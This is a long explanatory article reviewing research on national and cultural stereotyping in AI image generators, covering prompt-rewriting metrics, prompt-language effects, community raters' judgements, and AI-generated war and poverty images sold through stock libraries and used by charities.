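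Prompt rewriting clearly determines much of an image's content before the image model starts. DALL-E 3's rewriter added the Sydney Opera House and a koala to "an opposition politician in Australia". GPT-Image's rewriter put "a lawyer in Finland" in front of snow-dusted buildings with a hint of the Finnish flag. Even when the prompt named no country, DALL-E 3's rewriter turned "a family" into a picnic with an East Asian mother, a white father and three children who were Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern.

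The first of the two scores, the Contextual Markedness Score (CMS), measures how far the rewritten text moves when the prompt names a place:

CMS = 1 − cos(e(baseline), e(place))

Here e is a list of numbers that represents a text, much like CLIP's lists for pictures and captions. Real lists are long, but this example uses two numbers. If the rewritten baseline for "a living room" is (1, 0), the American version is (0.8, 0.6) and the Finnish version is (0.6, 0.8), then the cosine with the baseline is 0.8 for the American text and 0.6 for the Finnish one. Subtracting each cosine from 1 gives scores of 0.2 and 0.4. The researchers average these scores over all the prompts for a place.

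The United States had the lowest score in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom at 0.24 to 0.35. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the highest, up to 0.47, and the Middle East and North Africa scored nearly as high. A score of zero isn't a realistic target, because a rewriter given "a living room" twice would write two somewhat different texts.

The American and British prompts were in English, like the baseline, which might explain their low scores. But language can't explain the whole ranking, because Germany, with prompts in German, came third, ahead of Australia and India, whose prompts were in English.

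The other score, the Cultural Flattening Score (CFS), measures whether the rewriter adds the same few words whatever the subject. The researchers collect the words the rewriter adds, leaving out place names and filler. A word is distinctive if the rewriter adds it often for one place and rarely for others.

Prevalence = distinctive words ÷ all the different words added for the place

Spread = prompts that received at least one of the ten most distinctive words ÷ all prompts

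CFS = (Prevalence + Spread) / 2

Suppose the rewriter adds 500 different words for one country, 100 of them distinctive, and at least one of the top ten appears in 252 of the 280 prompts. Prevalence is 0.20, spread is 0.90 and the score is 0.55. For another country, 150 of the 500 words are distinctive, but at least one of the top ten appears in only 112 prompts. Prevalence is 0.30, spread is 0.40 and the score is 0.35.

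Urman and colleagues argue that only high prevalence and high spread together indicate flattening, and say they chose the ordinary average to penalise lopsided scores, but it does the opposite. A geometric mean would penalise them, and would give the first country √(0.20 × 0.90), or about 0.42. The real countries at the top of the ranking are just as lopsided as this invented one, with prevalence of 15 to 22 percent and spread of 77 to 96 percent, so they rank highest because of spread alone. The ranking is still useful, because spread by itself is close to what most people would mean by flattening.

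| Place | Markedness | Flattening | Typical added words |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Lowest (0.21–0.31) | Among the lowest | suburban, skyscraper |
| Switzerland | Moderate | Among the highest (above 0.48) | alps, chalet, snow |
| Finland | Highest (up to 0.47) | Among the highest (up to 0.55) | snow, pine, birch |
| Some Arabic-speaking places | High | Moderate | differ by country |

Heavy marking and heavy flattening therefore don't coincide. A rewriter could describe a Moroccan office, bus and wedding in three quite different ways, all far from the baseline, which would mark the place heavily without flattening it. It could also put a snowy peak in the window of every Swiss room and change little else, which would flatten the place with little marking. An audit that measured only the distance from an American norm would miss much of the Swiss problem.

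The lists of distinctive words contain familiar national stereotypes. Egypt gets "pyramid", "sphinx", "pharaonic" and "hieroglyph", Mexico gets "sombrero", "mariachi" and "cactus", and Saudi Arabia gets "desert", "thobe" and "palm". But the method selects words that are rare for other places, so "pyramid" would top the Egyptian list even if the rewriter used it in a modest share of prompts. The lists show what the rewriter associates with a place, but the spread is needed to tell how indiscriminately it uses those associations. The spread is high enough for Switzerland and Finland to make a strong case for overuse.

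The three systems largely agree, with any two ranking a given pair of places in the same order about 80 percent of the time on either score. But two of the three come from OpenAI, so they are not fully independent.

### The same prompt before and after rewriting

For the causal test, Urman and colleagues used two open image models that don't rewrite prompts, SDXL Lightning (a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL) and FLUX.2. They gave each model the original prompts and GPT-Image's rewritten versions for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, all in English. The model Qwen2.5-VL then described each image in words, and the researchers scored the descriptions the same way they had scored the prompts.

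Pictures from rewritten prompts were further from the baseline for all four countries in FLUX.2, and for every country except India in SDXL. This is not strong evidence of stereotyping, because rewriting adds detail of every kind, and any detail can move a picture away from a plain one. In FLUX.2, the typical increase in distance was largest for the United States, although the rewriter adds little that is culturally distinctive for that country.

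The words in the descriptions are more telling. The table gives the percentage of pictures whose description contains each word.

| Word | Country and model | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| union (as in Union Jack) | UK, FLUX.2 | 11.7 | 40.1 |
| union | UK, SDXL | 2.2 | 18.2 |
| rain | UK, FLUX.2 | 0.0 | 8.8 |
| desert | Australia, FLUX.2 | 0.0 | 14.3 |
| desert | Australia, SDXL | 1.5 | 9.6 |
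| suburban | US, FLUX.2 | 1.8 | 12.9 |
| kurta | India, FLUX.2 | 7.8 | 16.7 |
| unpaved | India, SDXL | 6.7 | 0.0 |

In each model, 13 words became significantly more common after rewriting, and only one or two became less common. "Kangaroo" and "outback" were distinctive of Australia only in pictures from rewritten prompts, as were "cobblestone" and "pub" for the United Kingdom. The flattening score rose most for the United Kingdom, by 34 percent in SDXL and 52 percent in FLUX.2. In SDXL, rewriting also made sunsets and sunrises, which are photographic rather than national clichés, more common in pictures of Australia and the United States.

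India is the exception, because the image models stereotyped it even without the rewriter. From the plain prompts, FLUX.2 drew bindis, dhotis and curry, and SDXL drew bare feet and unpaved streets. The rewriter added marigolds, the Taj Mahal and rangoli, the patterns that people draw on floors for festivals, and SDXL stopped drawing unpaved streets. So the rewriter partly replaced a stereotype of a poor country with one of a festive country. Some Indian viewers might prefer the change, but neither version looks much like an everyday setting such as an office in Pune.

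Both versions of a prompt go through the same image model and the same annotator, so a fixed bias in either largely cancels out. The researchers also checked 150 descriptions by hand and found no invented cultural details. A few clichés could still come from the annotator, for example if a flag biased it toward describing rain.

The test covers four English-speaking places and one rewriter, a small language model called GPT-5.4 nano. Because it pairs that rewriter with other companies' image models, it shows what effects the rewritten text can have, but not exactly what effects it has inside ChatGPT.

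FLUX.2 may not be entirely free of hidden text either. In many newer models, a language model processes the prompt under a standing instruction from the developer, called a system prompt, and passes the result to the part that draws the image. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) list FLUX.2 among these systems. They decoded such a language model's interpretations of neutral prompts like "a botanist" and often found gendered words, which became much rarer when they removed the system prompt. The people described in the decoded text matched the people in the picture 64 percent of the time. The study covered occupations, not places, but the same mechanism could add assumptions about a country before FLUX.2 draws anything.

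Urman and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Switzerland, giving the two image models each prompt in German, French or Italian, then in English with "in Switzerland" added, and then in GPT-Image's rewritten English. Rewriting the English prompt brought in lederhosen and fondue. Changing the language brought in words with no obvious connection to Switzerland, such as "billboard", "shrine" and "stovetop". The researchers did not remove pictures in which the model had misunderstood the German or Italian, so those misunderstandings may explain part of the language effect.

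Other rewriters can push pictures in other directions. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared two open systems with and without their own rewriters, on 960 social scenes that could express different values. One of its scales runs from −1, for scenes where people are at ease with uncertainty, to +1, for scenes where they want rules and certainty. HiDream's rewriter moved its pictures from −0.36 to +0.18, while FLUX.2's rewriter moved its pictures from +0.41 to +0.14.

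One prompt described a person acting on a choice between a family celebration and a personal plan. HiDream's rewriter dropped the family and put the person on a mountain summit with outstretched arms. This example didn't involve a country, but the rewriter again specified something the user had left open.

Rewriting a prompt can also improve the picture. *CulturalFrames* (2025) took the 20 worst-performing prompts from each of ten countries and had a language model add the kinds of detail that human raters had found missing, such as family members or ritual objects. An automatic score for how well FLUX's pictures matched their prompts rose from 7.3 to 8.4. The harm from rewriting therefore depends on what the rewriter adds, and one told to fill specific gaps may do better than one that adds local colour to everything.

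### The language of the prompt

Many people presumably write prompts in languages other than English. Ideally, a model would depict "an Egyptian person" the same way whether the prompt is in Finnish or Korean. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026) tested this in *SoS* with seven open models, none newer than 2024. The title stands for "surface over semantics", meaning that the model follows the language of the prompt more than its meaning.

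They combined 171 nationalities and similar identities with three words for people and three phrasings, and had native speakers translate the prompts from English into 13 other languages. For each picture they calculated

SoS = cos(average picture for that identity, picture) − cos(average picture for that language, picture)

Each term measures how similar the picture's CLIP embedding is to an average embedding. Suppose a Finnish prompt asks for an Egyptian person, and the resulting picture has a similarity of 0.70 to the average for pictures of Egyptians and 0.75 to the average for pictures from Finnish prompts. The score is 0.70 − 0.75 = −0.05, so the picture is closer to the average for Finnish prompts than to the average for Egyptians.

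Six of the seven models had a negative average score, the lowest being −0.048 for Stable Diffusion XL. The exception was AltDiffusion, a multilingual model, which averaged +0.05 but still followed the language for Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, which were not among its training languages. Holtermann and colleagues had three people judge 450 of the pictures, and the judges agreed with the score in 95 percent of the cases where it pointed to the language.

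The main finding is that every model but one shows a "strong" tendency to follow the surface in at least two languages. The researchers call a tendency strong if it falls in the lowest quarter of all 98 combinations of model and language, so about 25 will be strong by definition, however weak the effect is overall. The finding therefore describes how the strongest cases are distributed across the models, but not how large the effect is in those cases.

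The pictures are better evidence. Finnish prompts often produced snowy forests, and one Stable Diffusion model included trees in more than 68 percent of its pictures for them. Descriptions of more than a fifth of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures for Amharic prompts included words such as "arid" or "sandy". Some effects have little to do with culture, because a model produces a picture even when it can't interpret the prompt. Kandinsky 3 often produced butterflies and dreamlike scenes for languages it processed poorly, and the descriptions of nearly a quarter of Kandinsky 2.1's pictures for Chinese prompts mentioned blood.

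Training data is a likely source of the cultural part. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) identified which country the captions in three large picture collections referred to, for 20 common things such as houses and flags. Among English captions that named a place, 48.0 percent referred to the United States, Britain or Canada, 3.8 percent to Africa and 1.8 percent to South America. Among the Spanish ones, 26.4 percent referred to South America. A model trained on such captions would learn to associate Spanish words with pictures from Spanish-speaking countries, which could mislead it when someone asks in Spanish for a picture of Norway.

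Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Where Culture Fades*, describe the opposite problem. When they gave multilingual models a bare noun, such as "a traditional building" in Turkish, the picture often looked culturally neutral or vaguely English. Naming a cultural style in the prompt brought the local look back, so the models had the knowledge but didn't use it. The researchers traced this knowledge to a few neurons in the text encoder, the part that turns the prompt into numbers. To test this, they switched those neurons off and had another AI identify the culture of each picture from 15 options or choose "unrecognisable". Its accuracy fell from 35.62 to 7.65 percent, close to the 6 percent expected from random guessing. Switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 33.04 percent.

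The two results conflict less than they seem to, because one of the two models Shi and colleagues examined was AltDiffusion, which followed the prompt's language least in the test by Holtermann and colleagues. The two groups also disagree about what a model should do. Shi and colleagues want a Turkish prompt for a building to produce a Turkish building, while Holtermann and colleagues consider strong influence from the prompt's language a risk, though they accept that it suits some prompts.

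In current systems, the prompt's language may matter less than the country it names. Lyu and colleagues tested six systems, including GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2, and scored their images on scales from −1 to +1. Switching the prompt from English to Chinese changed no value by more than 0.09 on average. Changing the setting from the United States to China, in English, moved the score for accepting unequal authority by 0.31. In one pair of pictures by Nano Banana 2, the guest talks with a higher-status host in the American version, but bows slightly and presents a gift with both hands in the Chinese one. These scores measure how people relate to each other, so a model could pass this test and still add snow to its images for Finnish prompts.

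Commercial rewriting also changes how the user's language can affect the picture. DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 returned every rewritten prompt in English, whatever language the user typed in, so that language could influence the picture only through the rewriter, which should prevent the butterflies. GPT-Image returned about half of its rewritten prompts in other languages, so language could still affect the image model directly. A Finn who types in Finnish might then get snow added by both the rewriter and the image model.

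### How much each part contributes

The share of a stereotype that comes from prompt rewriting varies with the country, the marker and the image model, and the causal test allows a rough estimate for single words. The word "union" described something in 40.1 percent of FLUX.2's British pictures with rewriting and 11.7 percent without it. If rewriting only adds flags and never removes them, it accounts for about 70 percent of the pictures with a flag after rewriting. The same calculation gives nearly 90 percent for SDXL, and about half for kurtas in FLUX.2's Indian pictures. Bindis, however, were distinctive of FLUX.2's Indian pictures only without rewriting.

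Urman and colleagues also report that, depending on the system, 33 to 46 percent of the words most distinctive of a place's pictures were already distinctive in the rewritten prompts for that place. This is not the share of stereotyping that the rewriter causes, because the image model might have drawn some of those things anyway, as the Indian pictures show. The effects of the rewriter and the image model also don't simply add up, since a rewriter can add little to a picture that is already full of clichés.

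Any stereotype that remains after removing the prompt rewriter comes from the image model, but not necessarily from its training data, because guidance, tuning and the text encoder also shape the output. According to *LightFair* (2025), the text encoder in Stable Diffusion introduces demographic bias and the part that draws the picture amplifies it. *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* (2026) argues that the two parts are too entangled to correct separately. Neither paper is about countries.

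Basu and colleagues show that the training captions are lopsided and that more pictures of a country don't necessarily mean more varied ones. Measuring what the data contributes would require training the same model on two different collections and comparing the results. That is expensive, and none of these studies did it.

Nobody has run the causal test on Egypt, Mexico or Saudi Arabia, whose word lists are among the most striking, and Cameroon is the only sub-Saharan African country among the 31 pairings. The test also depends on companies letting outsiders read the rewritten prompts. Urman and colleagues had planned to include xAI's image generator, but around March 2026 its interface began returning an empty field in place of the rewritten prompt.

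## How people from the depicted places judge the images

The people depicted are often best placed to judge whether a picture is demeaning, because they know, for example, that a garment is worn only at weddings, or have heard the same joke about drinking for years. Knowing that a prompt rewriter added the chalet to a Swiss picture doesn't settle that question.

Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023), in *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, asked 540 people in 27 countries to rate, from 1 to 5, how well generated pictures of ten ordinary things, such as a house, a wedding and a kitchen, reflected their own surroundings. The pictures came from DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.4. Pictures from prompts that named no country averaged 2.39, and only the American and Indian averages exceeded 3. Naming the country raised the overall average to 3.49, a gain of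 1.44 points for DALL-E 2 and 0.75 for Stable Diffusion. Some of that gain came from flags, which were one of the ten things. Raising the flag rating from 1 to 5 would alone add 0.4 to the average.

The researchers also checked whether CLIP, the program used in several of the nationality audits, could replace the raters. It matched people's choice of the more representative of two pictures 52.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The survey covered only resemblance, though, and people can find a picture of their street accurate and still be insulted by it.

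### Expecting to see yourself

In *I don't see myself represented here at all*, Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024) studied Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 133 online workers and 14 interviews. The workers saw 50 pictures of "a person" and arranged 20 of them in a diamond of eight rows, from closest to their expectations at the top to furthest at the bottom. The researchers also used cosine similarity to find the model's most typical depictions of a person, meaning the pictures most like the other 49.

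If the workers had chosen at random, each picture would have appeared in about 53 of the 133 diamonds. Four of the five most typical pictures appeared in only 31 to 39. The third most typical appeared in 74, but 39 people put it in the single bottom cell, compared with about three expected by chance. The picture that people most often placed in the top two rows ranked 40th out of 50 for typicality. Only 19 people placed it there, so the workers agreed much more about what didn't look like their idea of a person than about what did.

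That part of the study concerned people in general. To study judgements of particular countries, the researchers interviewed Stable Diffusion users and showed each user 50 pictures for each of two prompts that matched their gender or nationality.

An Egyptian woman said that "Egypt is a lot more than sands, pyramids and sphinxes". A Chinese woman noticed people in masks, which she attributed to Covid. A Canadian man of Asian descent did not identify with any of the Canadians depicted. Interviewees from Bangladesh and Pakistan said the people in the images looked like villagers.

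An Indian man from a city partly defended the model, saying it made sense that the pictures were rural because most Indians live in the countryside. But he had still expected one or two that looked like him. That was a modest expectation, since even if only a fifth of Indians lived in cities, a proportional set of 50 pictures would include about ten city dwellers.

A Bangladeshi woman was surprised to find no women among the pictures of "a person from Bangladesh". The pictures of Bangladeshi women seemed fairly accurate to her, but she was upset that none showed anyone from her own Indigenous community, even though she knew it was small. Proportional representation would not resolve this complaint. If a community makes up 1 percent of a country, a proportional model would leave it out of a set of 50 pictures about 60 percent of the time.

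The angriest response came from a Venezuelan woman, who spent the first few minutes of the task "too mad to talk". Eight of the 50 pictures of "a woman from Venezuela" were black squares, which Stable Diffusion substitutes for pictures its filter flags as too sexual. Others showed women with few or no clothes. A Mexican woman found one black square among the pictures of Mexican women and called several of the others sexualised. The three nonbinary interviewees, from India, Britain and Australia, objected that the model drew nonbinary people as slightly altered women.

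The Venezuelan woman also said that the women in the images all had the same nose. Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan cite similarity scores of 0.62 to 0.79 within the set as confirmation. But the pictures of "a person" scored 0.67 to 0.83, so by this measure the pictures of Venezuelan women were slightly more varied. The score covers the whole picture, including clothes, background and lighting, so it probably can't detect a repeated nose, and her observation is better evidence than the score.

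The interviewees, one or two from each country, already used Stable Diffusion and spoke fluent English. The researchers do not treat them as spokespeople for their cultures, partly because that would repeat the homogenisation they criticise in the model.

### Stereotyped in Switzerland, demeaning in Uganda

Researchers can ask separately whether a picture is stereotyped and whether it is demeaning, much as ViSAGe separately rated how offensive its words were. In *Back to the Communities*, Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025) asked people both questions about pictures of their own countries.

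Thirty-four people from many countries took part in workshops intended to produce a checklist of cultural elements that could serve as a benchmark. The participants, especially the experts in cultural studies, warned against a universal test. Many found pictures "kind of off" without being able to say why. Participants also disagreed about a picture of children using technology in a Congolese village. A South African woman thought it reflected everyday life in rural Africa, while a British woman found the children regimented and compared such pictures to those that aid organisations used to distribute.

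The researchers then dropped the checklist and recruited small groups from Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, South Korea, Switzerland and Uganda. Each group had one member of the research team and two outsiders. Google's Gemini app generated three pictures for each of 13 prompts per country, such as "a birthday party in Uganda", for a total of 312 pictures. Raters wrote down what they expected before seeing the pictures. For each picture, they answered yes or no to whether it contained stereotypes and whether it had demeaning connotations, and rated its coherence and their own satisfaction and feelings.

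Across all eight countries, raters found stereotypes in nearly 75 percent of the pictures, and demeaning connotations in half of those. The Swiss raters found stereotypes in every picture of Switzerland but nothing demeaning. The Ugandan raters called 60 percent of the pictures of Uganda demeaning, the highest share of any group. Those pictures showed only rural places and poorer people, even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital. One rater objected that a house "does not have to be a grass-thatched hut in 2025".

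Most Ugandans live in the countryside, so rural pictures are a reasonable answer to a prompt about Uganda, though a narrow one if nothing else appears. Rural pictures of Kampala can't be justified this way, because it is a city.

The Swiss result shows that a stereotyped picture need not be demeaning. The contrast with Uganda holds even if the two countries had different shares of stereotyped pictures. If all the demeaning pictures were stereotyped, as the overall figures imply, at least 60 percent of the stereotyped Ugandan pictures were demeaning, compared with none of the Swiss ones. If raters found stereotypes in 75 percent of the Ugandan pictures, that share would be 80 percent.

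Switzerland had one of the highest flattening scores for rewritten prompts, so a developer who prioritized countries by a count of clichés would fix its images long before those of a country whose people feel insulted.

The 60 percent figure is less reliable than it looks. Kiden and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For "demeaning", alpha was only 0.09 among the Ugandan raters, who agreed that many of the pictures were demeaning but hardly at all on which ones. If three raters each flagged 60 percent of 39 pictures independently of one another, all three would flag only about 8 of the same pictures, but about 25 would still get at least two flags.

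The Swiss raters scored 1.00 for agreement on both questions because nobody ever gave a different answer. They disagreed a great deal about coherence (alpha = −0.26). The only Swiss German rater gave low marks to pictures of people in lederhosen, which are Bavarian, while the two French-speaking Swiss raters didn't notice the mistake.

Some of the prompts also invited stereotypes. Four of the 13 contained the word "typical" or "traditional", and others asked for a landmark, a local product or a mythical figure. Gemini also tended to return very similar pictures for similar prompts sent close together, and the researchers suspect the app was reusing earlier work. The 39 pictures may therefore represent rather fewer than 39 independent attempts.

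### Wealth, tourism and the history of being pictured

Raters explained their judgments partly in terms of tourism. The Swiss raters liked the pictures of their country and said they matched an idealised Switzerland that the country promotes, partly to attract visitors. The Ugandan raters disliked theirs, and one worried that the pictures would put people off visiting and so hurt the economy.

Kiden and colleagues give more importance to power. The Swiss raters felt that their country had a say in how others see it, so a cliché did them little harm. Many pictures of Uganda came from tourists and aid organisations, so an image of a thatched hut adds to the many similar pictures that Ugandans didn't choose.

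A simpler explanation is wealth, or at least the wealth shown in the picture. A chalet and a thatched hut are both old-fashioned rural houses, but foreigners pay to stay in the chalet and tend to see the hut as a sign of poverty.

Comparing Uganda with Switzerland can't separate these explanations, because the two countries differ in all of these ways. The other groups help a little. Nigeria, like Uganda, is far poorer than Switzerland, was a British colony and has appeared in many charity appeals, yet its raters called only 3 percent of their pictures demeaning. So neither national wealth nor colonial history alone can explain the ratings, unless the three Nigerian raters were unusual, which is quite possible. Gemini may also have drawn Nigeria as colourful and Uganda as poor. The Nigerian raters complained mostly about overly patterned clothes and breakfasts unfamiliar to Igbo families.

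Ireland is a rich country that was once under British rule, and foreigners have long caricatured its people as drinkers. Many of Gemini's pictures of Irish families included alcohol. One rater complained that "everybody must think the Irish absolutely do nothing but drink", and the group's summary describes the pictures as an accumulation of small insults. A history of being caricatured can apparently make a stereotype hurt even in a rich country. But the group also laughed, and gave the family pictures fairly positive emotional ratings.

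South Koreans objected for a reason that the explanations for Uganda don't cover. Gemini mixed Chinese and Japanese features into its images of South Korea, and the raters found this demeaning because outsiders so often confuse the three countries.

A better test would vary the pictures but keep the same raters. Ugandans could judge pictures their own tourist board would choose, such as gorillas and green hills, and Swiss people could judge run-down farmhouses. If the Ugandans accepted the gorillas and the Swiss objected to the farmhouses, the content of the pictures would explain most of the difference. If the Ugandans objected even to the gorillas, the history of how Uganda has been pictured would look more important.

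### Students searching for failures

For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) recruited students at universities in Cape Coast in Ghana, Kano in Nigeria, and Mangalore and Phagwara in the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab. In an exercise known as red teaming, the students wrote prompts, viewed 12 pictures per prompt from a mix of seven models, including versions of Google's Imagen and Stable Diffusion, and submitted the pictures they considered harmful, with an explanation. The resulting dataset, PLACES, contains 26,139 prompt-picture pairs.

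Students chose "stereotypes and bias" more often than any other harm type on the form. They could also choose "other" and describe the problem in their own words. The researchers used a language model to group these comments, then coded the groups by hand. They left Nigeria out of this step because only 0.3 percent of its submissions had such comments. They sorted the complaints about how people and cultures appear into three categories.

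| Category | Prompt | What the students reported |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | "Yakshagana artist" (a theatre form from Karnataka) | The costume and make-up of generic classical dance |
| Erasure | "vada pav" (an Indian potato snack in a bun) | Western fast food, such as burgers and fries |
| Erasure | "An Ewe surgeon performing heart surgery" (the Ewe are a people in Ghana) | A white man operating on a sheep |
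| Stereotyping | "bride in Indian marriage" | Only North Indian weddings |
| Stereotyping | "Gods worshipped in India" | Only Hindu gods |
| Demeaning | Streets, homes and workplaces in the students' regions | Poverty and dirt |
| Demeaning | "American guy dressed as indian" | A "jungle man" |

Erasure was the most frequent problem. The students often found that nothing in an image identified the place it was meant to show. Audits that count stereotypes, such as sombreros, would miss much of this because they detect places that a model marks too heavily. A burger shown in place of an Indian dish, for example, isn't a stereotype of India. The model either hadn't learned the dish or didn't use its name, and produced its default instead.

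The demeaning pictures most often showed poverty, which matches the Ugandan complaint. The students also reported that models associated Pakistani men and Kashmiris with violence.

Some objections fit none of the three categories. The researchers call these "normative dissonance", meaning that the picture broke a local rule. A Ghanaian student flagged a man waving with his left hand, which people there consider rude. In Karnataka, a prompt for Indian children greeting their elders respectfully produced a child shaking hands, but the student expected the child to touch the elder's feet. A rater from elsewhere would probably have missed both problems.

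PLACES can't show how often any of this happens. The students submitted only failures, under weekly quotas in India and for payment per prompt in Ghana and Nigeria, so a model that erred once in a hundred pictures could fill the collection as easily as one that erred every time. The introductory workshops may well have made the students quicker to report poverty, too. The researchers illustrated hate and harassment there with the prompt "Indian man eating with hands on a street", which had produced a malnourished-looking, half-dressed man in the middle of a road. For Ghana and Nigeria they changed "Indian" to "African".

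Many of the prompts named the subject that caused offence, such as "A Sikh man smoking" in front of the Golden Temple. A model that draws this has followed an offensive instruction, which is a different problem from drawing a dirty street when the prompt asked only for a street.

### Who speaks for a country

Recruitment limits all of these studies. Basu, Babu and Pruthi tried to reach people in 88 countries and got enough answers in 27 countries, nearly all rich or middle-income. They received two answers from Nigeria, one from Pakistan and none from Egypt or Ethiopia. The PLACES students were younger and better educated than most people around them, and the researchers think the students had probably seen more Western media.

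In small groups, personal differences can also look like national opinion. The two men in the Nigerian group saw nothing demeaning in a picture of "a person in Nigeria", while the only woman did. She was also the only one of the three still living in Nigeria, so her sex, residence or personal taste could explain the difference. In the Korean group, only the youngest rater flagged the models' tendency to give people double eyelids, a feature valued in Korean beauty standards. Groups of similar people agreed more, but agreement among three women of the same age doesn't make their views more typical of their country.

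Emigrants and residents may judge the images differently too. Irish people living abroad reacted more strongly to the pints of Guinness than those at home, because the pictures reminded them of remarks they had put up with as foreigners. People at home see the same picture more as a family joke. In the Nigerian group, the resident was the one who objected. A study that recruits only people living abroad, as is convenient for a British or American university, could therefore overestimate or underestimate how strongly residents object.

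Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, held workshops in which residents of two Indian states, Kerala and Tamil Nadu, described how pictures should and shouldn't show objects such as Kerala's snake boats. A language model then scored pictures against these descriptions. The researchers treated participants as experts on their own experience, not as representatives, and kept the two states separate because people in one may not know the other's objects.

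*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) collected ratings from three disability organisations in Kenya and the United States. Each organisation chose one person, who consulted its members and then rated generated pictures from 1 to 5. A model trained on those ratings predicted the same person's further ratings better than standard measures did. Relying on one person avoids disagreement between raters but hides any disagreement among the members.

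The ratings measure how a community wishes to appear, which can differ from how it lives. The Kenyan organisation for blind people wants pictures of blind students in school and blind adults in careers, to counter the belief that educating blind children is pointless. That is a good reason to want such pictures, even if they overstate the number of blind professionals in Kenya. The Swiss raters likewise did not mind images of Switzerland that they recognised as idealised. A publisher who wants accurate pictures for a schoolbook would therefore need evidence other than the approval of the people depicted.

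## Where the images are used

People who publish AI images often didn't generate them. Some stock libraries, which license ready-made pictures, now sell images that their contributors made with an image generator, and newspapers and charities can buy them. A model's default depiction of a war or a slum can therefore appear beside an article whose editor never used the model.

### War pictures for sale

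After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, contributors to Adobe Stock uploaded photorealistic AI pictures of the war that followed. Customers paid to download them, and some news outlets published them without labelling them as AI-generated. Adobe then banned AI pictures whose titles imply a newsworthy event, according to PetaPixel's *Adobe Stock Changes Policy on AI Images Depicting Real Events* (2023).

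Spaggiari, Gemini and Brilli (2024), in *Generic War Imaginaries*, examined Adobe's rules and traced some of the pictures. Contributors had to label AI pictures and certify that the people in them were fictional. But Adobe filed each picture under "photos" or "illustrations" based on how much it looked like a photograph, and it banned references to real events in titles but not in keywords, so a customer searching for the war could still find an invented picture of it among the photos.

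Researchers found 97 online uses of six pictures that press reports had called widely shared. Most were in articles criticising the use of AI pictures. In the other articles, the captions often mentioned war and destruction in general, and they rarely disclosed that the pictures were AI-generated. Pictures with such general captions were used like stock photographs, to illustrate war rather than to prove that a particular air strike happened.

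Editors use real photographs this way too, as the *New York Times* did with Aranda's picture from Yemen. But a reader could trace that photograph to a real mother and son, and can trace a generated picture only to a listing in a stock library.

The six pictures came from coverage of the scandal, which partly explains why so many of the 97 uses were articles about it. Pictures that nobody complained about may have circulated differently. Spaggiari and colleagues also compared the colours of 762 of the most downloaded images. Colour did not clearly distinguish AI pictures from photographs, though the AI pictures tended to be darker. They describe these results as preliminary.

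Adobe's *Generative AI content guidelines*, updated in June 2026, now bar descriptions that imply a real news event from keywords as well as from prompts and titles. Adobe also keeps AI pictures out of its Illustrative Editorial collection, but it still files photorealistic ones under Photos. The guidelines don't mention stereotypes, and they mostly govern the words attached to a picture. A contributor who generates an image of a bombed street and labels it "ruined city" would seem to comply, even if buyers think of Gaza.

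### Poverty listings

PetaPixel's *Aid Agencies Are Using AI Images Instead of Real Photos* (2025) reports that in October 2025, a search for "poverty" on Adobe Stock or Freepik returned scores of AI-generated images. *Why AI-generated 'poverty porn' fake images need to be stopped* (Benest, 2025) describes images of "Asian children" swimming in rivers of waste and of volunteers in baseball caps hugging grateful African children. The volunteers are white, like the ones Nano Banana Pro drew by default. One caption recommends an image of a young mother "amidst the chaos of war in Africa" for awareness campaigns, though the café behind her is intact.

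The listings Benest saw were clearly marked as AI, so buyers knew the images were generated. Freepik's chief executive, Joaquín Abela, blamed demand and compared trying to stop it to drying out the ocean. He has a point, since "mourning woman" was a search category in photo archives long before image generators existed. But Adobe changed its rules on war pictures within weeks of the war's outbreak, so a library can at least decide what it lists. The listings don't show how many of these pictures sold.

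### An invented child in place of a real one

Aid organisations publish AI pictures too. In *The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era*, Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues (2025) drew attention to a collection of more than 100 of them and warned of "poverty porn 2.0", after critics' term for pictures that exploit suffering to attract attention or money.

The best-known cases involve large organisations. PetaPixel reports that the United Nations took down a video containing AI "re-enactments" of sexual violence in conflict after the *Guardian* asked about it, while a Plan International video with AI imagery stayed online. In 2023 Amnesty International illustrated police violence in Colombia with AI pictures, including one of riot police gripping a screaming girl. According to the Oslo peace research institute PRIO, Amnesty labelled the pictures and said it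 wanted to avoid exposing real protesters, but withdrew them after critics said the pictures put its credibility at risk.

The fullest defence comes from Furniture Bank, a Toronto charity that works in its own country, helping families who have no beds or tables. Kershaw explains in *Compared to What?* that the charity had never photographed clients in crisis, because that meant taking cameras into their homes at the worst moment of their lives. Its earlier pictures showed empty rooms. In 2022, for a campaign named "The Picture Isn't Real, But The Reality Is", it spent $600 on AI pictures based on stories that clients had written and volunteered. Conventional photographs would have cost about $60,000, which the charity was never going to spend.

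Alenichev says organisations like synthetic pictures because they are cheap and the organisations don't have to bother with consent. Kershaw objects that Alenichev is treating the protection of a client's privacy as laziness. Without AI pictures, Furniture Bank would have had no pictures of people at all. That defence is weaker for large aid agencies that have photographers and have long sent them out.

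Charity Right, a British charity that provides school meals abroad, tested AI images as a way to protect children's identities, spare its staff difficult trips and save money. *AI vs Team* (2023) describes Reddit advertisements that used either the charity's own photographs or unlabelled Midjourney pictures of children. The AI advertisements got 723 clicks from 486,901 views, and the photographs got 815 from 342,247. The charity gives the click rates as 0.21 and 0.24 percent, but the counts work out at 0.15 and 0.24 percent, so people clicked on the photographs about 60 percent more often.

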